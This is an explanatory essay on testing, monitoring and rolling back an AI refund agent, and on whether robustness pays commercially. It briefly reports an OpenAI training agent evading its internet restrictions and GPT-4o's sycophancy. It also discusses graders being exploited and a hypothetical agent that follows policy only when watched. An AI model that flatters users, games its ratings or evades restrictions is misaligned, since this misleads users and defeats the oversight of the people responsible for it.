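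A budget of zero leaks means that the retailer must respond to any leak, not that it expects none. If a month passes with no known leak, and somebody would have noticed one, the retailer can conclude only that leaks occur in fewer than about 1 in 100,000 requests.

Budgets also give managers a reason to overlook failures, since unrecorded failures don't count against the budget. The people who grade conversations should therefore not report to the person whose new features depend on the grades.

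### Releasing to a few customers first

The retailer can begin by running the agent silently on real requests while staff make all the decisions, as Penda did with its error-checking software. This does no harm, but it can't show how customers react to the agent's replies. Next, the agent can propose decisions for staff to confirm. Pan and colleagues advise limiting early use to tasks with human confirmation, and holding back irreversible actions until the controls have worked in real use. After that, the agent can decide a small share of requests alone.

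The same approach works for each later version. Suppose the current version fails on 0.5 per cent of requests, and the retailer wants to know whether the new one fails on 1 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a rise, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, it needs roughly:

requests per version ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 7.85 comes from choosing 80 and 5 per cent. The formula gives about 4,700 requests for each version. If 500 of the 10,000 daily requests go to the new version, the comparison takes a little over nine days.

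If the new version is that bad, about 47 of its 4,700 requests will fail, about 23 more than with the old one. Giving it to every customer at once would cause about 470 extra failures over the same nine days. The retailer could instead finish within a day by sending half of all requests to each version, and about the same number of customers would use the new version. But few complaints would have arrived by then, and the retailer would miss any fault that appears only at weekends.

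The retailer should assign customers to versions at random, because if the new version received only the simple requests, it could fail less often without being better. It should keep each customer on the same version so that someone who writes again doesn't get a different decision. The retailer should also decide how many requests to include before the test starts, but stop the test at once if the agent discloses an address.

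Staff would need nearly 1,600 hours to find the failures by reading all 9,400 conversations at ten minutes each. Instead, the retailer could have them read only the conversations marked by the model grader, which catches 75 per cent of failures and wrongly marks 5 per cent of good conversations. Because the grader misses some failures, each version would then need about 6,200 requests, which would take 12 to 13 days. Staff would read around 690 conversations, which would take 115 hours.

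A trial like this detects only large changes. Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent would take about 86,000 requests per version, or nearly six months if each version receives 500 a day.

### Monitoring when the right answers arrive late

The agent may get worse after release even if nobody changes it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies and articles on this problem. It distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and right answers changes. When the retailer starts selling furniture, the agent gets messages about scratched tables, which is data drift. When the retailer cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, customers write the same messages, but many should now get a different answer, which is concept drift.

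*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) discusses an imagined system that has learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as a loss of smell. The virus mutates, and after a few years those symptoms are less common among people who have it. Doctors could anticipate the problem if they knew which symptoms the system relied on, but they may not know this about a learned system.

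Comparing the agent's decisions with the correct ones can reveal drift, but the correct decision often becomes known late or never. A customer may take a week to complain that the agent wrongly refused her a refund, and she will probably not complain at all if it gives her one she wasn't owed.

Complaints can therefore fall while the agent gets worse. Suppose it makes 30 wrong refusals and 20 wrong payments a day, and the only complaints come from a third of the wrongly refused customers, which gives ten complaints a day. If the agent becomes more lenient and makes 10 wrong refusals and 70 wrong payments, daily failures rise from 50 to 80 while complaints fall to about three. The retailer should also count complaints by the date of the request. The latest week will always look too good, because some of its complaints won't have arrived yet.

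Naveed and colleagues explain that teams often lack the right answers, so they use drift as a substitute. They watch for changes in the inputs, such as more messages about gifts, or in the outputs, such as a higher share of refusals. These measurements are available immediately, but they can't show whether the agent is wrong. A rise in refusals might mean that the agent has started misreading dates, or that more people are trying to return things too late. If nobody had replaced the 60-day policy in the document store, neither measurement would have changed, although the agent would have been wrong about every order between 30 and 60 days old.

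Alarms on many measurements also produce alert fatigue. If the retailer checks 20 measurements every day, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it should expect an average of one false alarm a day. Pan and colleagues advise choosing a method by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from noticing a problem late.

The retailer can check whether the agent's answers are right in two other ways. Every hour, it can send the agent 50 requests with known answers, with payments switched off. If the supplier updates the rented model overnight, this should quickly reveal a major change. To detect a change in the customers, which this test would miss, staff can grade 100 randomly chosen conversations a day, or 3,000 a month. At a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, they would expect 15 failures a month, though chance could produce anything from 8 to 23. If the rate doubled, they would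 probably know within a month but not within a week.

### Rolling back

When a new version is worse, the quickest repair is usually to go back to the previous one. An agent's version consists of its model, prompt, documents, tools and limits. If the retailer restores last week's prompt but keeps this week's documents, it will be running a combination that nobody has tested. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old model, so the retailer's contract should guarantee access to it for some months.

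A rollback doesn't recover lost money or undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger. It can also disrupt conversations already under way. If the new version promised a customer a refund on Monday and the old one takes over on Tuesday, the old one needs a record of that promise. A rollback also won't help if the problem came from a change in the customers rather than in the agent.

Detecting a problem helps only if somebody acts on it. In August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI had designed its new monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Mint reports that on 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, within the target, but the training run stopped only about two and a half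 hours later.

With a cap of $25,000 an hour, the same delay could cost the retailer $62,500. Its night staff should have the authority to suspend payments without waking a manager, and the most serious alerts should suspend payments automatically. OpenAI's guidelines from the following week recommend a similar arrangement, in which an urgent alert notifies a person on call and pauses the run.

### Reviewing incidents without blame

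Suppose the agent pays 200 refunds under the old 60-day policy because an employee forgot to remove the document. If the review ends with a warning to the employee, the next person may forget too, and will have a good reason to keep quiet about it. In a review without blame, reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew. They build a timeline from the records, ask what each person could see at the time, and look for the conditions that let one mistake lead to 200 payments. Here they would find that the document store accepts two current policies and that nobody is responsible for checking it. They give each repair a named owner, a date and a new test.

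This doesn't excuse deliberate wrongdoing, and an employee who sells customers' addresses should still lose her job. The retailer should also review errors that its other safeguards caught. Mowshowitz argues that a model's attempt at a forbidden action should count as an incident even if something prevented it. If the payment system rejects a $400 refund for a $40 kettle, the customer never notices, but the retailer learns of a fault without losing money.

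### What OpenAI and Anthropic missed in 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to roll it back three days later. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings, and had not fully considered how people's use of the model changes over time.

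OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a fuller review. Before the release, the company's standard tests had gone well, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, felt the model's manner was slightly off. None of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it decided to release the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the review to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) concludes that developers should test for behaviour problems as they would for any safety risk.

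The retailer could easily repeat this mistake. Customers who get their money tend to click the thumbs-up, even when the policy doesn't entitle them to it. An agent trained on those clicks would learn to approve almost every request, and customers in a small trial would be very happy with it.

Anthropic took much longer to find its problem. In August 2025, users complained that its Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. One bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August, according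 to Anthropic's status page, which Willison quotes.

Users' complaints about Claude looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of hardware, and three overlapping bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic found that one of them, a routing bug, initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if all those answers had been useless, the average score on a test would have fallen by less than a percentage point, and an agent's benchmark score typically varies by more than that between identical runs. The bug spread after a routine change to how Anthropic divided work among its servers, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints rose sharply at the same time, but nobody immediately connected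 them with the change.

Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The company decided to make its tests more sensitive and to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. The retailer could have noticed a similar fault sooner by recording which server, model and prompt handled each request, and comparing complaints across them. The sycophantic update, in contrast, changed the model's manner for every user, which is probably why OpenAI noticed within days.

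Both reviews are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't check most of the details. They are still useful because they include facts that embarrass the companies. In both cases, people noticed the problem before it showed up in the standard measurements.

### Repairs and new versions

To see whether repairs are working, the retailer can fit a reliability growth model to its failure counts. A common one is:

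expected total failures after t requests = a × tᵇ

If b is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if b is below 1, the rate is falling. Suppose the agent fails 1,500 times in its first 300,000 requests and 900 times in the next 300,000, or 2,400 times in all. Doubling the number of requests multiplied total failures by 1.6, so b is about 0.68. If this pattern continues, the total will reach 3,840 after 1.2 million requests. At 300,000 requests a month, that would be about 720 failures a month over the next two months.

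Two months is far too short a time to establish a curve, and the forecast assumes that repairs continue at the same pace and do no harm. A single repair can also seem to work when it hasn't. Teams tend to repair whatever failed most last month, and if that month was partly bad luck, the next will probably be better even without the repair. The retailer can check by looking at failures that the repair shouldn't affect. If wrong refusals fall by half after a repair to the date reader, but requests for a second photograph do too, the repair probably isn't the reason.

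Retraining makes these comparisons harder because it can affect every kind of request at once. Pan and colleagues would give each retrained model its own version number and compare failures before and after. How much the old evidence still counts depends on the argument it supported. Suppose the agent has handled 3 million requests without leaking an address. If the access rules made leaks impossible, that record still counts after retraining, because the rules haven't changed. But it is little evidence about the new model if the old one could have leaked addresses and simply didn't. The retailer can use its reliability case to work out what to test again.

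| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Proof about refund totals; tests of access rules | All tests of the agent's behaviour; how often it makes the same mistakes as the AI checkers |
| Two sentences of the prompt | The same | Regression tests, and tests of whatever the sentences concern |
| Returns policy | The same | Expected answers in the tests; instructions for graders; contents of the document store |
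| Payment tool | How the agent judges damage | Proof about refund totals; fault injection |
| Customers in another country | Tests of access rules | Stakeholders' requirements, hazards, the mix of requests and most behaviour tests |

The rule is harder to follow when a system changes itself, for example by storing lessons from past conversations or adjusting its own parameters. Pan and colleagues propose treating every lasting change as a new version, testing it independently, and requiring a person to confirm important changes. They warn that a higher score after such a change may mean only that the system has found a way to exploit its grader.

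## Whether robustness is a competitive advantage

Tests, staged releases and incident reviews cost the retailer money, and a rival that skips them could release its own refund agent months earlier. Whether the careful company gains or loses depends on customers, courts and competitors as much as on engineering. Pushmeet Kohli thinks it gains, but economists who model competition between AI companies reach conflicting answers, and there is little evidence from real businesses.

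### The seatbelt argument

Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that he sees safety work as "enablement", though a lot of people see it as a kind of tax that brings a company nothing in return. His example is a drive round the world. A driver without a seatbelt will almost certainly get through any one kilometre, because a crash is so unlikely, but over the whole journey a driver who wears one is much more likely to reach the end.

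The same arithmetic applies to any failure that would ruin a company. The table shows the chance of avoiding such a failure, assuming each use carries the same independent risk.

| Number of uses | Ruinous failure once in 10,000 uses | Ruinous failure once in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Less than 0.01% | 37% |

Suppose a company is worth $10 million and can spend $500,000 to make ruinous failures ten times rarer. If it expects only 100 uses, the work raises its chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points, which is worth about $90,000. If it expects 10,000 uses, the gain is 54 points, or $5.4 million. The work pays for itself at about 570 uses, which the refund agent reaches in under an hour and a half.

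Kohli thought developers should understand how a system behaves before they use it where safety is critical, but that they could be less careful with experiments and proofs of concept. He gave the example of software that transcribes speech quickly and quite accurately, but that nobody would use for a discussion at the United Nations if a mistake could start a war. Robustness can therefore open markets that a merely capable product can't enter.

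Rabanser and colleagues make a similar argument about agents. They expect reliability to remain a barrier to deployment unless developers work on it separately from accuracy. In their view, an agent that works unsupervised where the stakes are high needs to be right 99.9 to 99.999 per cent of the time before unpredictable failures stop mattering. They accept lower reliability in tools whose output a person reviews. A supplier whose agent is right 99 per cent of the time could therefore sell the retailer an agent that assists its refund staff, but would struggle to sell it one that replaces them.

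The seatbelt argument works for drivers because they are in the car when it crashes, but a company that releases a faulty system may not be harmed when the system fails.

### Hidden quality and harm to others

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, starts from a position close to Kohli's. If buyers know how safe a product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse it. A company that sells a dangerous product also risks lawsuits, stricter regulation and damage to its reputation. But these incentives depend on information that buyers of AI often lack. Airline passengers can't assess aviation software, and a neural network is even harder to judge from outside. Buyers could learn from failures after release, but only after somebody has been hurt.

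A trial before purchase may not help much. If two suppliers offer the retailer refund agents with the failure rates in the table above, even the worse agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 trial requests without a ruinous failure. The retailer will usually see two clean records and buy the cheaper agent, so the better supplier can't charge for the extra reliability it spent money on.

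A product can also harm people who neither bought nor sold it. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake defect, which put pedestrians and other drivers at risk as well as the owners. Courts buy software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but the defendant suffers if the estimate is biased. With the refund agent, a small business that sells through the website may lose money because of the agent's mistake. A company has little financial reason to prevent such harm unless the law or bad publicity makes it bear the cost.

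### The advantage of releasing first

Competition can lead companies to test their systems less. A company that releases first may win customers who find it inconvenient to leave, and may secure scarce data, hardware and staff. If one company saves time by testing less, its rivals have a reason to do the same. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, a term they take from earlier work by Armstrong and others.

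The invented figures below show how two companies can end up worse off this way. They split a $100 million market equally if they release together, but if one releases first, that company takes $70 million. Careful testing costs $5 million, and a company that skips it later loses $15 million to failures. Each cell gives company A's profit, then company B's, in millions of dollars.

| | B tests carefully | B rushes |
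|---|---|---|
| **A tests carefully** | 45, 45 | 25, 55 |
| **A rushes** | 55, 25 | 35, 35 |

A earns $10 million more by rushing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and make $35 million each, when they could have made $45 million each if neither had rushed.

If failures cost a careless company more than $25 million, careful testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. It also becomes the better choice if releasing first brings less than $10 million in extra sales. Askell and colleagues accept that the advantage of releasing first may be small or absent. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes, and some researchers think they often do better than the pioneer. The paper explicitly analyzes the more pessimistic cases.

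Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by being early, don't race to the bottom in the same way. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In the example, that means raising the $15 million.

### Later models and an experiment

In more recent models, firms can change speed over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-maximising firms each choose how fast to develop a technology, from a full stop to maximum speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what current safety methods can handle, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When the firms are level and only slightly past the safe point, both pause, but when they are far past it, they race, probably because safety methods would take too long to catch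 up for a pause to be worth the lost profit. Faster safety research does not prevent this race, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh that appears to be the same one, and adds that firms find it harder to hold back when they can't see each other's capabilities. Robustness is again at a disadvantage because it is hidden, this time from competitors rather than customers.

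In at least one respect, people seem to behave much as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants race to develop a technology in three versions of a game, each with a different maximum risk. Unsafe choices sped up participants' progress but added to their own risk. How often participants made these choices varied with their position in the race, not with the level of risk or their general attitude to risk. A simplified game can't show how a company with lawyers and a board would act, but the finding casts some doubt on the idea that higher stakes are enough to make competitors careful.

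Competition can also push the other way. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one supplier that rents a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Each business's cost per sale is:

cost = a + b ÷ nᵝ

Here n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents, and β sets how quickly more data reduces that cost. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the accident cost.

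Suppose two agencies sell services that score 0.8 on the model's similarity scale of 0 to 1. Each has costs equal to 40 per cent of the highest price any customer would pay, and each earns $1 million. Safety work costing $500,000 would cut an agency's costs to 30 per cent of that price. Under Tsoy's profit formula, with the supplier's fees left out, an agency that does the work alone earns $1.63 million before paying for it, and its rival's profit falls to $790,000. The rival then gains by doing the same work. Once both have done it, each earns $1.36 million, or $860,000 after paying for the work, which is less than before. Their customers get safer chatbots than they would have if the agencies had decided together.

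Tsoy finds that competition generally has this effect on the businesses that use a model. The model's supplier, however, may spend too little on safety, because a safer model would help every business that uses it and the supplier can't collect all of that gain in fees.

Tsoy's model differs from the race models mainly in its assumptions. It assumes that accidents cost the business money through lost reputation or penalties, and that nobody gains by releasing early. It also leaves out catastrophic risks. The model therefore fits a refund agent fairly well, but we can learn little from it about companies competing to build the most capable systems.

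### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would be less able to do safety research.

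Outsiders can't verify this motive, and a company that only wanted to sell more would probably give the same explanation. Either way, Anthropic expected that if it paused, it would lose business it couldn't win back. Askell and colleagues would predict this, since they say cooperation is more likely when a company's losses are limited if its rivals don't reciprocate. A company that pauses alone has no such protection. But companies don't always give in to competitive pressure. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that year.

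### Christiano's reply to Kohli

Kohli also claimed more broadly that making a system robust and making it capable are the same project. Wiblin suggested that a bridge that falls down isn't really a bridge, and that bridge builders therefore don't leave safety to separate specialists. Kohli agreed. A few months later, Wiblin put Kohli's views to Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend. Bensinger (2019) posted the exchange on the forum LessWrong as *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*.

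Christiano agreed that getting a system to do what people want is closely tied to making it more capable, and he thought people would more likely than not find a good solution. But he distinguished work that changes when things happen from work that changes how they turn out. If all AI research sped up equally, safety methods and dangerous capabilities would both arrive sooner, with the same balance between them. He therefore considered work on an average product "roughly a wash" for the long term, though he thought an engineer who cared about robustness would make many small decisions that helped.

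He also distinguished the failures that stop a product from selling from those that could do the most lasting damage. A refund agent that misunderstands the returns policy loses money from the first day, so its supplier will fix it. Christiano was more worried about very capable systems that understand what people want but aren't trying to provide it. In an invented small-scale version, a refund agent knows the policy but follows it only when staff are likely to check, otherwise approving whatever gets it a good rating, and its sales could still be excellent.

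The two men are closer on methods. Christiano was enthusiastic about adversarial testing and verification, which Kohli's team was working on, because ordinary training gives a system no information about catastrophes that don't appear in its training examples. He was less optimistic about the outcome, and put the chance of losing most of the future's value at tens of per cent.

Bensinger wrote that his views were much closer to Christiano's than to Kohli's, but he was more worried than either. Christiano thought faster AI progress would matter little in the long term, whereas Bensinger would consider it bad news. Another commenter, John Maxwell, gave Kohli some support. He couldn't think of any grand theory that had proved useful in computer security, so he thought it plausible that safety-minded people working on the details of new systems would do some good.

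Kohli's claim holds up well for failures that users notice and dislike, less well for those they don't notice, and least well for those they enjoy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the version of GPT-4o that flattered them, so OpenAI's market signals were misleading.

### Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving taxis look like a natural test of the seatbelt argument, because they make millions of trips and their crashes are hard to hide. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi struck her, then dragged her as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. The fine for lying about the crash was $500,000, according to a headline in AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous* (2024).

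GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) reports that GM had invested more than $10 billion since 2016. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* cites company filings that show $2.4 billion invested, over $10 billion in operating losses and less than $500 million in revenue. The two reports probably count investment differently.

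Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept growing. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo reached 14 cities that September. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month.

Waymo's safety record also looks good. It reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same areas. The published figures imply about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

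The best check on this is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. It took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. If the human rate is exact, chance means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 per cent. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

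IIHS also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to the 82 per cent that Waymo reports for a longer period. The agreement is reassuring, but the researchers had to judge which crashes a driver would have reported, and Waymo quotes IIHS's chief research officer in a section of its website about research partners. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped, so the comparison doesn't extend to driving in general.

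Waymo won, but nobody can show from these figures that it was safer than Cruise. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 89 for Waymo, including crashes that happened while a person was supervising. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for Cruise. A passenger choosing between the two companies in 2023 couldn't have compared their safety either, which is an example of the hidden-quality problem. Waymo's decision to publish suggests one remedy, because a company with good figures gains by showing them. In theory, customers should then become suspicious of rivals that don't publish, but those rivals still haven't published their figures.

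Even a clear difference in safety wouldn't prove that safety decided the outcome. GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and did not list safety among its reasons. Waymo had started in 2009 and had a very rich parent company willing to wait. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* describes the business as costly and "full of reputational pitfalls", which seems fair.

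There is better evidence that the crash, and Cruise's conduct after it, seriously harmed the company. The $500,000 fine was trivial, equal to less than five hours of the more than $1 billion a year that GM expected to save by restructuring Cruise. Losing the permits mattered far more, because Cruise could no longer carry passengers without a driver in the state where it had built its business. A regulator made the failure expensive, which the market alone might not have done.

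Waymo's growth doesn't yet show that robustness is profitable either. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that its cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles. Rides increased tenfold in two years, which shows that people want the service, but not that the fares cover the cost.

### Software teams and business buyers

DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade about how often they release changes and how often those changes fail. It has repeatedly found that fast teams also tend to be stable, which suggests that careful engineering needn't slow a company down. But in the 2024 report, which sorted teams into four groups, about 20 per cent of changes failed in the second-fastest group, compared with about 10 per cent in the slower third group.

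The same report estimated that a 25 per cent increase in a team's use of AI was associated with a 7.2 per cent fall in stability and a 1.5 per cent fall in the speed of delivery. A year later, AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability. These are correlations in what people report about their own teams. Automated tests may make teams both faster and more stable, or well-run companies may be better at testing, speed and stability. DORA also studies how teams deliver software, which doesn't show whether the product is safe.

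Surveys of business buyers provide even less evidence. In McKinsey's 2025 survey on AI, nearly a third of respondents said their organisations had suffered consequences from inaccurate output. These buyers have a reason to want reliability, but that doesn't show they would pay more for it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the industry has no good tools for measuring agents' reliability, so even a buyer willing to pay more would have trouble telling which supplier's agents were more reliable.

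### Insurers and courts

Insurers pay for failures, so they have a strong reason to find out how often failures happen. Several have preferred to avoid the risk. In January 2026 the American company Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Other insurers sell policies made for AI. In 2025, for example, Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

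Insurance premiums could reveal differences in reliability that are otherwise hidden. In the earlier example, one address leak in 10 million requests cost the retailer an average of $182,500 a year. Leaks a tenth as frequent would cost $18,250, so an insurer who could tell the two agents apart could charge about $164,000 less for the safer one. By the rule of three, showing that leaks occur less than once in 100 million requests takes 300 million requests without a leak. The retailer would need 82 years to collect that many, but an insurer with a hundred such customers using the same agent could do it in ten months. Until insurers have those records, they have to guess at the risk, and excluding AI from coverage costs them the least.

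Courts can also make a company pay for its system's failures. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The decision does not bind other courts, but it makes it harder for companies to disown what their chatbots tell customers.

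The award against Air Canada was too small to deter companies. Suppose a chatbot's mistakes cost 1,000 customers $650 each, and ten of them take the company to a tribunal and win. The company repays $6,500 of the $650,000 that customers lost. Liability gives a company much less reason to be careful when each loss is too small to be worth a claim, as most wrongly refused refunds are. Bad publicity probably cost Air Canada more than the award did, but nobody has published a figure.

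Deloitte's Australian firm had more to lose. In October 2025 it agreed to repay the last instalment of a contract worth about 440,000 Australian dollars, after an academic noticed invented references in its report for the government. He could find them because the report was public and anybody can look up a reference. If the mistakes had been in a confidential forecast, the client might never have known. The refund doesn't show whether Deloitte lost later work, which would be the better test of Kohli's claim.

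### When robustness pays

Robustness is most likely to be a competitive advantage when a company expects to use or sell the same system many times, as in the seatbelt argument. A start-up that needs only one good demonstration to raise money has less to gain from it than a company that uses the refund agent repeatedly or hopes to sell it to a hundred shops.

Customers also have to notice failures and connect them with the product. They notice a double payment or a crashed taxi, but a customer who is wrongly refused may assume she misread the policy. Published failure rates, independent tests and insurance prices can help if they are based on how much the product is used as well as how often it fails.

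If customers don't notice failures, or the failures harm someone else, liability or regulation has to penalize the company. Losing its permits penalized Cruise far more effectively than its fine did.

The difficulty of switching suppliers can strengthen or weaken a supplier's incentive to make its system robust. Suppose a shop brings a supplier $500 in profit a month and normally stays for five years. If a failure drives the shop to a rival and moving back is too much trouble, the supplier loses up to $30,000. A buyer who expects to be tied to a supplier for years also has good reason to test thoroughly before signing. After signing, though, the same difficulty may keep the buyer there through many failures, which gives the supplier less reason to prevent them. Difficult switching also increases the reward for signing up customers first. It therefore favours robustness mainly when buyers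 can judge reliability before they commit, or when failures are bad enough to make them leave anyway.

The refund agent meets these conditions for some kinds of failure and not for others.

| Kind of robustness | Who notices a failure | Is the market likely to supply enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying available on a busy day | Everyone, at once | Yes |
| Paying each refund only once | The retailer's accountants | Yes |
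| Treating customers with unusual requests or imperfect English well | Mostly those customers | Only if they complain or are numerous |
| Protecting small businesses from wrong refunds | The businesses, weeks later | Only if they can leave or claim the money back |
| Making the rented model safer for every shop | Nobody in particular | Probably not, because the supplier gets only part of the benefit |
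| Preventing a rare, enormous leak | Nobody, until it happens | Probably not |
| Behaving the same way when nobody is checking | Possibly nobody | No |

Even full liability gives a company too little financial incentive to prevent an enormous leak, because the company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a retailer worth $10 million has a 1 per cent chance each year of a leak that would do $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the retailer's own expected loss is only $100,000, so its owners have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Askell and colleagues raise the same concern about catastrophic AI failures, where the gap between the harm and what any company could pay would be far larger.
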